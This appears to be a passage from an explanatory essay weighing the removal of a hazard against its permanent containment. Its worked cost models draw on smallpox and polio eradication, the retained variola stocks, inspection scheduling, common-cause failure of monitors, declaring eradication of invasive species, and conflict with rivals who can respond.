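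The same reasoning applies to guarding a dangerous object. If the guards in the running example cost 20 a year instead of 0.5, even a decision-maker who discounts at 3 per cent should pay 100 for removal, because the guards alone would cost 667 in present value. Expensive, near-perfect containment makes sense as a permanent policy only if removal is impossible or very expensive.

### What smallpox and polio cost

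Eradicating smallpox saved far more money than it cost. Works in Progress' *How the world wiped out smallpox for under two billion dollars* gives the total cost in today's money. The United States had no smallpox, but it had been spending about $150 million a year on routine vaccination and import controls, or roughly $1 billion in today's money. American savings alone would have covered the worldwide cost in about two years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, saving $1 billion a year forever is worth about $33 billion, more than 16 times the cost. This doesn't include the value of the lives saved. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to Asher's *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (2026).

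Smallpox eradication did not look like a good investment beforehand. When the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed a five-year programme in 1953, most national delegates objected that smallpox was a regional problem and that a failed campaign would damage the organisation's credibility. The worry about credibility was reasonable. WHO launched global campaigns against yaws, a painful infection of the skin and bones, in 1952 and against malaria in 1955. The yaws campaign cut cases by about 95 per cent and the malaria campaign cleared dozens of countries, but neither disease disappeared. Eradicating smallpox turned out to be cheap partly because workers learned to vaccinate each patient's contacts and the people around them instead of whole populations, a saving nobody could have included in a 1953 estimate of the cost, K.

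If failure would leave things as they were, a removal attempt is worth making when K is less than its chance of success times C, the cost of containment. For the patient decision-maker in the running example, K is 100 and C is 750, so the attempt needs only about a 13 per cent chance of success. Smallpox eradication would have passed this kind of test even if its advocates had thought failure much more likely than success.

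Polio has been much harder to eradicate. Barrett and Hoel derived a cost-benefit rule for eradication and applied it to the polio campaign, but any such rule needs an estimate of the cost of finishing, which the campaign has estimated poorly. In 1988 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, set a target of eradicating polio by 2000. The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) reports 48 cases worldwide by 24 October 2026. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that 42 of them were in Afghanistan, twice as many as the country had in all of 2025. Afghan health authorities attribute the increase to the return of refugees from Pakistan, the only other country where wild polio is still endemic.

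Pakistan has come closer to ending polio. It had 31 cases in 2025, compared with an estimated 20,000 in the early 1990s, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026). *WHO sees 'historic opportunity' to end polio in Pakistan* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in July 2026, when the year's count stood at three, WHO saw a "historic opportunity" to end the disease there and called the next six to twelve months critical. By early October the count had doubled to six, with five of the cases in one north-western province, even though the country had already run four nationwide vaccination campaigns that year and protected more than 45 million children, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (2026).

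A campaign with very few cases left can therefore still be many years from its end. Those years add to K, which for an eradication campaign is roughly the yearly cost multiplied by the number of years it takes. In 2024 the campaign's partners extended their current programme from 2026 to 2029 and raised its budget from $4.8 billion to $6.9 billion. Spending per year didn't rise, so the whole increase came from the extra years. Forecasts of the finishing date have been too early for a quarter of a century, and anyone estimating K for a similar project should allow for the same mistake.

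Money already spent is no reason to continue or to stop. At each point the decision-maker should compare the remaining cost of removal with the remaining cost of containment. If the patient decision-maker spends 100 on removal and then learns that it will take another 100, they should still pay, because containment (C) still costs 750. But a project that overruns seven times in this way costs 800 in total, more than containment would have. Each payment looked right given the estimate at the time, but the mistake was to keep believing estimates that had always been too low.

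Giving up on eradicating polio would also be expensive. The world now combines intensive vaccination with very few cases, which Barrett and Hoel's result rules out as a permanent policy. If countries gave up, they could either cut back on vaccination and see cases rise from the current 48 a year, or keep up the present effort and pay for it for ever.

If polio is eradicated, the savings will come more slowly than they did with smallpox. The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus that occasionally regains its strength and causes outbreaks, so countries will have to withdraw it once the wild virus is gone. Health authorities plan to keep giving an injected vaccine for at least ten years after that. In the running example's terms, paying K would reduce m but not end it immediately.

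Eradication also requires every country to take part. Suppose the disease survives in only one country, and wiping it out there would cost 60, save that country 20 and save the rest of the world 200. The world should clearly pay for it, but the country would refuse to do so alone. Barrett concludes in *Global Disease Eradication* that coordination will not always be enough, even when the global benefits exceed the costs, and that eradication generally requires strong international institutions. An estimate of K that covers only vaccines and health workers leaves out the cost of getting the last country to agree.

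### The value of waiting to find out

Removal usually can't be undone, and some sources of risk might turn out to be useful, so containing one instead can have *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this problem for wild land, which a government can leave alone now and develop later, but can't restore once developed. They showed that when better information is on its way, losing the chance to act on it is a reason not to develop now, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. In the same year the French economist Claude Henry showed that people who replace an uncertain future benefit with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

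Suppose there is a 50% chance that next year somebody will find a use worth 900 for the risk source. Removing it now gives up 450 on average, so removal costs the patient decision-maker 100 + 450 = 550. Keeping it permanently costs 750. If these were the only choices, removal would be better.

The decision-maker can also contain the source for one year, at an expected cost of 1.5, and then decide. If it proves to be worth 900, removing it would cost 1,000 and keeping it 750, so the decision-maker keeps it. If it proves worthless, removing it costs 100. The average cost of waiting is

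1.5 + ½ × 750 + ½ × 100 = 426.5,

which is 123.5 less than removing the source immediately. Discounting over the single year hardly changes the answer. The benefit comes entirely from the case where the source is valuable, in which waiting saves 250. That case has a probability of one half, so the saving averages 125, and the year of containment costs 1.5.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the news could change the decision. If the source were worth at most 600 instead of 900, removing it would cost at most 700, which is less than 750. The decision-maker would then remove it whatever the news was, so waiting would waste 1.5.

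There must also be some chance, even a small one, that the news will arrive. In the example with 900, a chance of a little over 1 per cent a year is enough to justify the cost of another year's containment. This makes the argument easy to abuse, because someone who doesn't want to decide can nearly always claim a 1 per cent chance of learning something next year. The claim is credible only if they can name what they might learn and explain how it would change their mind.

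Removal is irreversible, but so is an explosion if containment fails. Once the bombs have exploded, there is no longer a choice between removing and containing them. Economists who study climate policy face the same pair of problems. A country can't recover the money it spends on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary, but it also can't quickly take back the carbon dioxide it emits while it waits to learn whether the equipment is needed. Neither kind of irreversibility always outweighs the other.

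In the running example, the chance of failure during the year of waiting is only one in a thousand, so the possibility of losing everything makes waiting only slightly worse. If the risk were higher in that year alone, waiting would still be better until the chance of failure reached about 12 per cent. But if L were 100,000, perhaps because the loss would end everything the decision-maker cares about, C would be about 50,000, and no discovery worth 900 could justify keeping the source. An irreversible failure therefore doesn't need a special rule, as long as L includes the value of everything the failure would make impossible.

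Waiting can also make removal more expensive. The hull of the *Richard Montgomery* has decayed too far for salvors to finish the job they began in 1944. If a year's delay raised K from 100 to 350 in the example, the average cost of waiting would be 551.5, and removing the source immediately would be slightly better.

### The smallpox virus in two laboratories

The eradication of smallpox left samples of the variola virus, which causes it, in freezers at two government laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Governments have argued for decades about whether to destroy them. In 1996 the World Health Assembly set June 1999 as the date for destroying them. In 1999 it postponed this to no later than 2002 so that research could continue, and WHO convened a committee to oversee all work with the live virus. In 2002 the Assembly dropped that deadline without setting a new one. Over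 the next two decades it repeatedly affirmed that the stocks should eventually be destroyed.

The present position is more favourable to keeping the smallpox virus. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee advised by consensus that the laboratories should retain it for research on smallpox and on mpox, a related disease. The World Health Assembly endorsed this advice in 2024 and plans to review the matter in 2029, or sooner if necessary.

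The main argument for destruction is that the virus could escape. The last person known to have died of smallpox, in 1978, was a photographer at the medical school in Birmingham, England, where researchers were working with the virus. An escape could be far worse now because countries no longer vaccinate against the disease. Advocates of destruction add that scientists have already sequenced the virus and can make vaccines without it. Asher reports that a review WHO commissioned in 2010 concluded that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. The People's Health Movement, an activist network that wants the stocks destroyed, points out in *Smallpox eradication* that inspectors still find things to improve at both laboratories.

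Those who want to keep the virus reply that the known stocks may not be the only ones. In 2014 workers at a government laboratory in Maryland found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and other stocks could start an outbreak or supply a weapon. New antiviral drugs would help in either case, and researchers want live virus to develop them. WHO's *Provisional Summary Record of the Eleventh Meeting* (2024) describes the Executive Board's debate on the question. The United States held that the stocks should be destroyed only when the world is ready for an outbreak and no longer needs them to develop countermeasures. Russia wanted more drugs with different mechanisms of action, which would require more work with live virus. Thailand still favoured destruction and argued that, until then, the countries that want to keep the virus should pay to supply developing countries with new vaccines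 and treatments at low cost.

The American position resembles an argument from option value and has the same weakness. It is strong if the laboratories are working on definite questions that they can finish answering. By 2019, as PHM recounts, the committee saw no further need for live virus in developing safer vaccines, disagreed about whether diagnostic tests required it, and still thought antiviral drugs did. The list of needs had become shorter, which suggests that the research was making progress. But the condition that the world be adequately prepared has no natural end, since preparation can always improve. In 2024 the US National Academies studied how research with live virus might help in an outbreak, but their *Public Release Briefing Slides Future State of Smallpox* listed the choice between destroying and keeping the virus as outside the study's scope.

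Destroying the stocks would remove only one of several ways smallpox could return. Suppose the two laboratories account for a fraction a of the total risk, and the rest comes from hidden stocks or from someone making the virus. Suppose also that further research on the stocks would reduce the harm of any outbreak by a fraction g. Leaving out the cost of running the laboratories, keeping the stocks is better when g is greater than a. For example, if the laboratories account for a fifth of the risk, the research must reduce the harm by more than a fifth to justify keeping the stocks. Nobody has reliable figures for either fraction, and two people who agree about the danger of an escape can still disagree about destruction because they disagree about how much the research would reduce the harm.

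Advances in synthetic biology have changed both sides of this comparison. WHO reported to the 2019 Assembly that the technology had made it possible to create variola virus from publicly available information with common laboratory procedures. A Canadian team had already published its reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from manufactured DNA. In 2014, The Scientist reported, Inger Damon of the CDC and two colleagues argued that advances in synthetic biology made the "ultimate final destruction" of the virus problematic. If anyone with enough skill can make the virus, the laboratories account for a smaller share of the total risk, and destroying their stocks achieves less.

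Synthesis also weakens the case for keeping the virus stocks, though supporters of keeping them mention this less often. Destruction is no longer fully irreversible if scientists can rebuild the virus when they need it. According to WHO, the committee noted in 2021 that one country had reconstructed the coronavirus behind Covid-19 from its published sequence before reporting its first case, and the committee counted this among the technology's benefits. WHO slides show that the research programme for 2020 to 2023 included sequencing dozens of stored samples. Each sample that scientists sequence reduces what would be lost by destroying the stocks. The ability to rebuild the virus therefore lowers both the option value of the stocks and the benefit of destroying them.

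The stocks retain some option value because rebuilding the virus would take time and a government might not want to permit it. Before the 2014 Assembly, The Independent reported doubts about whether the United States and Russia could trust each other to destroy all their stocks. Neither country could easily prove that it had done so, and if one secretly kept some virus, the other would have given up its research without removing the danger.

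The stocks are probably worth keeping while scientists are still testing particular drugs against them, because those drugs would help in an outbreak from any source. Once that testing is finished, there will be little to gain by waiting, and even a small chance of an escape will be a good reason to destroy the stocks. The 2029 review would be more useful if governments agreed beforehand which results would complete the testing.

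## What monitoring catches, misses and can confirm

The running example treats the residual failure probability, p, as a fixed one in a thousand a year. In practice, p depends on what happens after a fault arises, such as a crack in a storage tank. The crack causes a loss if the people guarding the tank miss it or repair it too late.

Let f be the average number of faults a year, q the chance that the guards detect a fault, and r the chance that they deal with a detected fault in time. They stop a fault with probability qr, so when faults are rare,

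p = f × (1 − qr).

One fault every ten years, with q and r both at 99.5 per cent, gives the p of the running example. Perfect detection would only halve p, because the guards would still respond too late to one fault in 200. If the guards can never respond in time, r is zero and p equals f, however well they detect faults.

Suppose a fault takes six months to cause a loss, a repair takes two months, and the guards inspect once a year. They have to find a fault within four months of its appearance, so they stop only a third of faults, those that arise in the four months before an inspection. Inspecting every four months would stop them all. But if repairs took seven months, even continuous monitoring would not prevent the losses.

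Surveys of the *Richard Montgomery* have shown parts of the hull shifting over several years, which leaves time to act, but there would be no time if a collapsing deck set off a bomb. Containment has to deal with such a sudden danger by preventing faults, as the removal of the masts did, or by limiting the loss, as the restrictions on ships and aircraft do.

### How often to inspect

Suppose that each inspection costs c and finds any fault that is present, and that an undetected fault costs d for every year it lasts. Inspecting every τ years costs c/τ a year. A fault is equally likely to arise at any point between two inspections, so it goes undetected for half the interval on average, a result that *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also derives. The total yearly cost is

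c/τ + fdτ/2.

Longer intervals save money on inspections but let faults last longer. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/τ² + fd/2, is zero, which gives

τ = √(2c/(fd)).

With c = 1, f = 0.1 and d = 20, the best interval is one year. Inspections and undetected faults then cost 1 each per year, for a total of 2. Inspecting twice as often or half as often raises the total only to 2.5, so getting the interval somewhat wrong does little harm. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the inputs, so someone who overestimates the fault rate by a factor of four will inspect only twice as often as they should.

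The cost d can include the risk of a disaster. If an undetected fault has a 2 per cent chance per year of causing a loss of 1,000, then d is 20. With yearly inspections, p is 0.1 × ½ × 0.02 = 0.001, as in the running example, although monitoring now costs 1 a year instead of 0.5. How often the guards inspect therefore partly determines p. To reduce p to one in a million, they would have to inspect about every nine hours, at a cost of 1,000 a year. No finite budget would reduce it to zero, as with the Dutch dikes.

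Engineers use approximations like this because, as *A Note on Computing Periodic Inspection Policies* explains, finding the exact interval requires a numerical search and knowledge of how failures are distributed over time. A fixed interval is wrong for something that is wearing out. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* lets the frequency of checks vary. By the formula above, the best frequency rises with the square root of the fault rate, so guards should inspect an old structure twice as often once its fault rate quadruples. The same paper gives a schedule that minimises the worst-case cost when nobody knows the probability of failure.

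Real inspections also miss some faults. *A quickest detection problem with false negatives* (2022) mentions medical tests for early cancer and PCR tests for Covid-19 that missed as many as 10 per cent of infections. If each inspection in the example finds a fault only half the time, a fault lasts one and a half intervals on average instead of half an interval. The best interval falls to about seven months, and the yearly cost rises from 2 to about 3.5.

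False alarms can instead lengthen the best interval between inspections. If one inspection in 20 raises a false alarm that costs 20 to investigate, the average inspection costs 2 instead of 1. If inspections otherwise find every fault, the best interval grows to about 17 months. However, *The Critical Horizon* (2026) finds that both missed faults and false alarms are reasons to place inspections closer together when the goal is to identify which step of a long process went wrong, because each error makes the evidence less clear.

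### Acting on an alarm

An alarm is less likely to be real when faults are rarer. Suppose again that inspections find every fault and raise a false alarm one time in 20. If there is a fault in one inspection in ten, about 70 per cent of alarms are real. If there is a fault in only one in 1,000, there are about 50 false alarms for every real one, so the guards of a very safe system can learn to ignore its alarms.

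Designers can also build a machine to ignore warnings. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, during which two of the four engines stopped over Europe. The tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the active one could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel and could warn of a low level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this was probably meant to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam, and investigators recommended that the device should always be able to trigger a warning.

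Even when an alarm is probably right, acting on it may not be the best choice. Sun, Hu and Ye (2025), in *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring*, study a craft such as a drone that may develop a defect during a mission. The operator has only noisy signals of its condition to decide whether to abort. Returning to base takes time, and the craft can fail on the way. A drone ten minutes from finishing and fifteen minutes from base may well be safer carrying on.

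Sun and colleagues prove that aborting is never worthwhile after a certain point in the mission. Before that point, in the simplest version of their model, the operator should abort only if the probability of a defect falls within a range whose upper limit is below 100 per cent. The common rule of aborting as soon as a defect is confirmed therefore can't be optimal. In ordinary maintenance, by contrast, replacing a badly worn part takes little time compared with the part's life, and the best policy is usually a simple threshold.

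In their case study of a drone, the time from defect to failure clustered around two different values. An operator who assumed a constant hazard, meaning that a defective drone was equally likely to fail at every moment, paid nearly 20 per cent more on average than one who used a better model.

### When monitors fail together

Adding a second monitor can reduce p. If two monitors each miss 1 per cent of faults, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.01 per cent of faults. But a power cut could disable both, or the same technician could have calibrated both wrongly. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*.

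The *beta-factor model* assumes that a fixed share, β, of each monitor's failures comes from causes that disable every monitor at once. If each monitor misses a fraction Q of faults, the chance that both miss is

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

If each monitor has a 1 per cent chance of failing (Q) and a tenth of its failures come from causes it shares with the other (β), the chance that both fail is about 0.11 per cent, eleven times the figure for independent monitors. Nearly all of that chance comes from the shared causes, so adding a third monitor barely helps.

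| Monitors, each missing 1% | No shared failures | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.11% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.10% |

Someone who already has two monitors should usually spend money on making them more different before buying a third. The beta-factor model assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures have a cause that also disables the others. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, report that this model is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics. β is typically between 1 and 10 per cent for well-designed equipment, and higher when the components share their surroundings, design or maintenance.

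A value of β that engineers measure on pairs of components is a poor guide to how larger groups fail. Lagos and Ávila compared six models of shared failure that gave the same results for every pair. In a system of 30 components with β at 50 per cent, the average number that failed together at the first failure ranged from about two to 15 across the models.

The best data come from nuclear power. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse records from American plants. They estimate that about 1.1 per cent of failures in one group of motor-driven pumps disable both pumps of a pair. The figure is 3.5 per cent for failures with an environmental cause, such as debris or extreme temperature. Common-cause events of all kinds fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. The decline is good for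 safety, but it leaves analysts with fewer failures from which to estimate β, and Ma and colleagues expect this problem to get worse.

Monitors can also fail together without sharing any parts, because some faults are harder to detect than others. Suppose one fault in ten is hard to detect, and each of two monitors misses a tenth of the hard faults and none of the easy ones. Each monitor then misses 1 per cent of all faults. Even if their misses are independent among the hard faults, both miss 0.1 per cent of all faults, ten times the 0.01 per cent we would get by multiplying their overall miss rates. A fault that one monitor misses is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to miss it too. Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments that found such dependence between separately written versions of the same software.

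Littlewood and Rushby propose a way round the problem for systems with a very simple backup. The British nuclear power station Sizewell B has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no flaws. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, and might have none. They therefore ask how likely the backup is to have any flaw at all, instead of how often it fails. A flaw is present or absent whatever situation arises, so a situation that makes the main system fail doesn't make a flaw in the backup more likely. Engineers can then multiply the probability that the main system fails by the probability that the backup has a flaw, on the cautious assumption that a flawed backup always fails when needed.

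In one illustration, the main system fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act, and the backup has a one-in-100 chance of being flawed. The product is one in 100,000. Adding another one in 100,000 for common causes, such as a mistake in the requirements for both systems, gives about two in 100,000. Better engineering of the two systems could reduce the product to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000. British guidance on civil nuclear systems recommends against claiming a probability below one in 100,000 for common-cause faults, because assessors can never rule out a shared mistake.

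Uncertainty about the monitors adds to this. Littlewood and Rushby cite a result that people should "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If we are 95 per cent sure that one system fails less than once in 10,000 times, and 90 per cent sure that a backup has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, we can be only 85 per cent sure that the combination fails less than once in 100 million, and the remaining 15 per cent doubt matters far more than a further tenfold cut in the failure rate.

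### Safeguards and carelessness

Better monitoring can also raise the fault rate f if the people it protects become less careful. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had offset the benefits of compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, although later studies mostly found a smaller effect. Suppose a new alarm in the running example cuts the share of faults that get through from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. With one fault every ten years, p falls from 0.001 to 0.0005. If the staff then put less effort into preventing faults, and faults become twice as common, p returns to 0.001.

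In *On Safeguards and Incentives*, Bourlès, Henriet and Sinclair-Desgagné model an employer who can't observe how much effort an employee puts into preventing failures. The employer can also buy safeguards, such as sensors or a double hull for an oil tanker, that make a failure less likely to become a disaster. They find that safeguards and effort are *strategic substitutes*, meaning that more of one goes with less of the other. Safeguards make a failure less costly to the employer, who then has less reason to pay a large bonus for avoiding one, so the employee tries less hard.

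In the model, the best contract leaves the employee equally well off after a minor failure and after a disaster. The employee can influence only whether a failure occurs, not how bad it becomes, so a harsher penalty for disasters would add risk to the job without improving the incentive. Real guards can often influence how bad a failure becomes, for example by raising the alarm early, and then the argument doesn't apply.

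If a legal minimum already forces the employer to buy more safeguards than it would choose, the employee's effort can rise without the employer cutting back on safeguards. Bourlès and colleagues also point out that too many safeguards might hurt morale by suggesting distrust, while well-designed equipment might make careful work easier. Anyone estimating p should therefore measure how often faults arise after a new safeguard is installed, instead of assuming that f has stayed the same.

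### Confirming that the source is gone

Monitoring is still needed for a while after a source is removed, to check that the removal worked. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the source has survived, and each search finds a surviving source half the time. Out of 1,000 such attempts, 800 succeed, and later searches find nothing. In about six of the other 200, five searches in a row miss the surviving source. After five clean searches, the chance that the source survives is therefore about six in 806, or 0.8 per cent. After ten, it is about 0.02 per cent, and more clean searches would reduce it further but never to zero.

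Conservation managers who try to rid an island of rats or a valley of a foreign weed have to decide when they have succeeded. According to Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, managers have usually relied on rules of thumb, such as declaring success after two years without a sighting for animals and three to five years for weeds. These rules don't account for how thoroughly people searched or how likely the removal was to work.

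Ramsey and colleagues illustrate the role of the starting probability with two islands where managers have put out poison for rats. The bait covered all of one island but left large gaps on the other. If the same searches find nothing on either island, we should be more confident that the rats are gone from the one with full coverage. If the removal had an 80 per cent chance of success, searches that would find a survivor 60 per cent of the time are enough to raise confidence above 90 per cent. If it had only an even chance, the searches would need to find a survivor 90 per cent of the time to give the same confidence. Past projects can help to set the starting probability. One database lists 1,081 successes among more than 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive species from islands. By contrast, *Declaration of local chemical eradication of the Argentine ant* counts only 10 to 15 documented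 successes against invasive ants in a century, so a manager fighting ants should start with much less confidence.

Managers often stop searching once they are 95 or 99 per cent sure of success. If they start out 90 per cent sure, their searches need about a 53 per cent chance of finding a survivor, if one remains, to reach 95 per cent confidence, and a 91 per cent chance to reach 99. The threshold is arbitrary, and Ramsey and colleagues describe an alternative that Tracey Regan and others proposed in 2006, in which managers stop when doing so minimises the cost of searching plus the expected cost of wrongly declaring success.

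Suppose that each search costs 1, that an undetected survivor will eventually cause a loss of 1,000, and that anyone who finds it can remove it cheaply. With the same 20 per cent starting probability, another search after five clean ones reduces the expected loss by 3.9, which is more than the search costs. After seven clean searches, an eighth would reduce it by slightly less than 1, so the manager should stop, even though there is still about a 0.2 per cent chance that the source survives. Ramsey and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of falsely declaring success is hard to estimate in practice, because it includes damage to wildlife and to the reputation of those who made the declaration.

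Searches can share failures, as monitors do. Some animals avoid traps, for example. If the usual kind of search would never find one survivor in ten, five clean searches in the example leave a 3.1 per cent chance of survival instead of 0.8 per cent, and more searches of the same kind cannot bring it below about 2.4 per cent. Using a different method, such as cameras or testing for traces of DNA, can help more than repeating the old one.

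This uncertainty affects the use of dogs to find yellow crazy ants. *Field quantifications of probability of detection and search patterns* puts the chance of detection at about 80 per cent in one assessment of a site, counting only the dog's closest approach to each spot. Counting every pass separately could raise it above 95 per cent. If the chance that ants survive is 20 per cent before the search, a clean assessment reduces it to 4.8 per cent using the lower figure and 1.2 per cent using the higher one. The higher figure is right only if a nest the dog misses on one pass is no harder to find on the next.

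Large areas create another problem, because small doubts about each part add up. If managers divide a region into ten zones and are 95 per cent sure that each is clear, they can be only about 60 per cent sure that the whole region is. Ramsey and colleagues therefore recommend continuing cheap monitoring, such as reports from the public, in zones already declared clear. Years without a sighting are much stronger evidence that animals are gone than that a forgotten bomb is gone, because surviving animals breed and become easier to detect over time.

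The same uncertainty applies to elimination in the running example. Adding the seven searches and the 0.2 per cent chance of an undetected survivor raises its expected cost from 100 to about 109. That is still far below the 750 for containment for the patient decision-maker, so the choice doesn't change. But the variance of elimination rises from zero to about 1,950, roughly twice that of one year of containment, although containment's risk recurs every year. The argument that only removal brings variance to zero therefore depends on a certainty that no search can provide. Anyone who chooses elimination also has to decide when to stop searching, and so how large a chance of an undetected survivor to accept.

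## When the danger is a rival who can respond

Unlike a sunken bomb, a rival state or an armed group may strike first or build up its weapons in response to a plan to remove it.

An attempt to remove a rival can have three results. It works with probability s. It provokes the rival into causing the loss with probability a. Otherwise it fails without provoking anything, and the decision-maker goes back to containment at a cost of C. The attempt costs K whatever happens, so its expected cost is

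K + aL + (1 − s − a)C.

Containment without an attempt costs C, so the decision-maker should attempt removal if

K + aL < (s + a)C.

The probability a also appears on the right because, if the loss happens now, nobody has to guard against it afterwards.

For the patient decision-maker in the running example, K is 100, L is 1,000 and C is 750. If s is 0.8 and a is 0.1, the left side is 200 and the right side is 675, so the attempt is much better. If s is 0.3 and a is 0.6, the left side is 700 and the right side is still 675, so containment is slightly better.

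A 60 per cent chance of provoking the disaster only just rules out the attempt because the patient decision-maker expects the loss to happen sooner or later anyway, so provoking it is only 250 worse than continuing containment. For someone who discounts at 3 per cent a year, C is 48 and provoking the loss is 952 worse. With s as high as 0.8 and a as low as 0.1, that person should still not make the attempt, even if it were free.

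The rival's expectations also affect C. Suppose a rival arms itself because it fears removal, and this doubles the yearly chance of the loss to two in a thousand. C rises from 750 to about 833. In the case where containment was slightly better, the right side becomes 750, which is more than 700, so the attempt is now better. By arming, the rival has given the decision-maker a reason to attack. But arming can also deter an attack. If it moved more than five percentage points from s to a, containment would be better again.

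### Fear of a first strike

Two sides can end up fighting even if neither wants to. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is reasoning the same way. Schelling called this the *reciprocal fear of surprise attack*.

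The table gives invented costs to one side, and the other side faces the same ones.

| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Attack | 20 | 60 |

Attacking a rival who would have waited brings a loss of 20 instead of none, but the worst outcome is being caught unprepared, which brings a loss of 100. If the rival attacks with probability q, the expected loss is 100q from waiting and 20 + 40q from attacking, so attacking is better when q is above one third.

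Suppose each side will strike first only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above one third. If each thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other intends to attack, neither strikes. Now suppose each also thinks that a peaceful rival has a 20 per cent chance of striking first out of fear. The total chance of an attack is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, so both attack. Lowering the gain from striking first would prevent this. If the loss from being caught unprepared were 80 instead of 100, neither side would attack unless it thought the chance of being attacked was above one half.

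Communication helps only if each side knows how the other reads its actions. Athens might build ships to preserve the balance of power and assume that Sparta understands this, while Sparta thinks Athens is preparing for war. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, distinguish public misperceptions, which lead to eventual cooperation, from private ones, which lead to conflict. An announced inspection whose results both sides see may therefore calm a rivalry better than secret surveillance of the same quality.

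### Wars to stop a rival from growing stronger

Fear of surprise doesn't explain wars in which one side attacks openly after months of preparation. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war is costly and risky, so rational states should be able to find a settlement they all prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the first would win a war with probability 0.6, and a war would cost each side 10. The first state expects 50 from fighting and the second 30, so both would do better than war under any division that gives the first between 50 and 70.

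One reason they may still fight is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one of them will later have a reason to break it. Suppose the prize is worth 100 this year and 100 next year, and a war now would decide who gets both. The first state's chance of winning is 0.6 this year but will fall to 0.1 next year, because its rival is growing. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to the first state. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year and should expect nothing next year, when a war would be worth nothing to it and its rival will have no need to offer it anything. It therefore attacks now, because 110 is more than the 100 it could get by waiting.

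Both states would be better off if the rising state handed over the whole prize this year and a further 20 next year. The declining state would get 120 instead of 110, and the rising state would get 80 instead of the 70 it can expect from war. But once the rising state is strong, nobody can make it pay the 20. The war happens because the rising state cannot guarantee this payment, even if both sides know all the facts and neither is hostile by nature.

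Fearon named two other possible causes: private information that states have reasons to misrepresent, and prizes that cannot be divided. In 2006 Robert Powell showed that the second is also a commitment problem, because two states could always hold a lottery for an indivisible prize if they could trust the loser to accept the result.

These models usually take the rival's growth as given. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro objected on the blog Duck of Minerva that a theory in which power shifts "just happen" cannot explain a war over a weapons programme, because a state chooses whether to have one. A state that expects to be attacked for starting a programme may decide not to start. The threat of an attack can therefore make the attack unnecessary, provided that the state making the threat can see whether its rival has complied.

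### When peace costs more than war

Rivals may also fight to escape the cost of guarding against each other. Suppose two states share an income of 100 a year equally, and each has to spend 20 a year on arms to keep its share, which leaves it with 30. A war would leave both with nothing for five years. After that, the winner would take the whole 100 a year and need no arms, and the loser would get nothing. If they are equally likely to win, each expects an average of 50 a year once the war is over.

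Over n years, peace is worth 30n to each state and war is worth 50(n − 5). War is better if n is more than 12.5. If the states plan for ever but discount the future, war is better at any discount rate below about 10 per cent. This reverses a familiar result in game theory, that people who care more about the future find it easier to cooperate. Here the patient states are the ones that fight, for much the same reason that the patient decision-maker in the running example chooses removal.

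Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) argue in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that anyone who settles peacefully gives up the chance of a permanent advantage, which compounds if doing better than an opponent today means doing better tomorrow too. McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, apply this argument to places where adversaries cannot enforce long-term contracts on arms. They show that even short-term agreements can break down there, although both sides would do better under them than in open conflict.

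The example assumes that states care only about averages. A state that regards its own destruction as more than twice as bad as losing half the income would need much better odds to choose war. The example also assumes that the winner never has to arm again. If the winner had to spend 40 a year occupying the loser's territory, each side would expect only 30 a year after a war, and fighting would never be worthwhile.

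Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, states that the costs of peace are enough by themselves to cause a war if, and only if, they exceed the costs of war. The costs of peace can include sanctions and tribute as well as arms. Coe explains the Iraq War this way, using a model in which the United States decides each year whether to contain Iraq. Containment makes Iraq less likely to obtain nuclear weapons and makes any war easier to win, but it imposes costs on both countries every year. Coe argues that the United States went to war because it expected to bear these costs for a very long time, and not because it feared a sudden shift in power, since containment kept Iraq's chance of obtaining nuclear weapons low.

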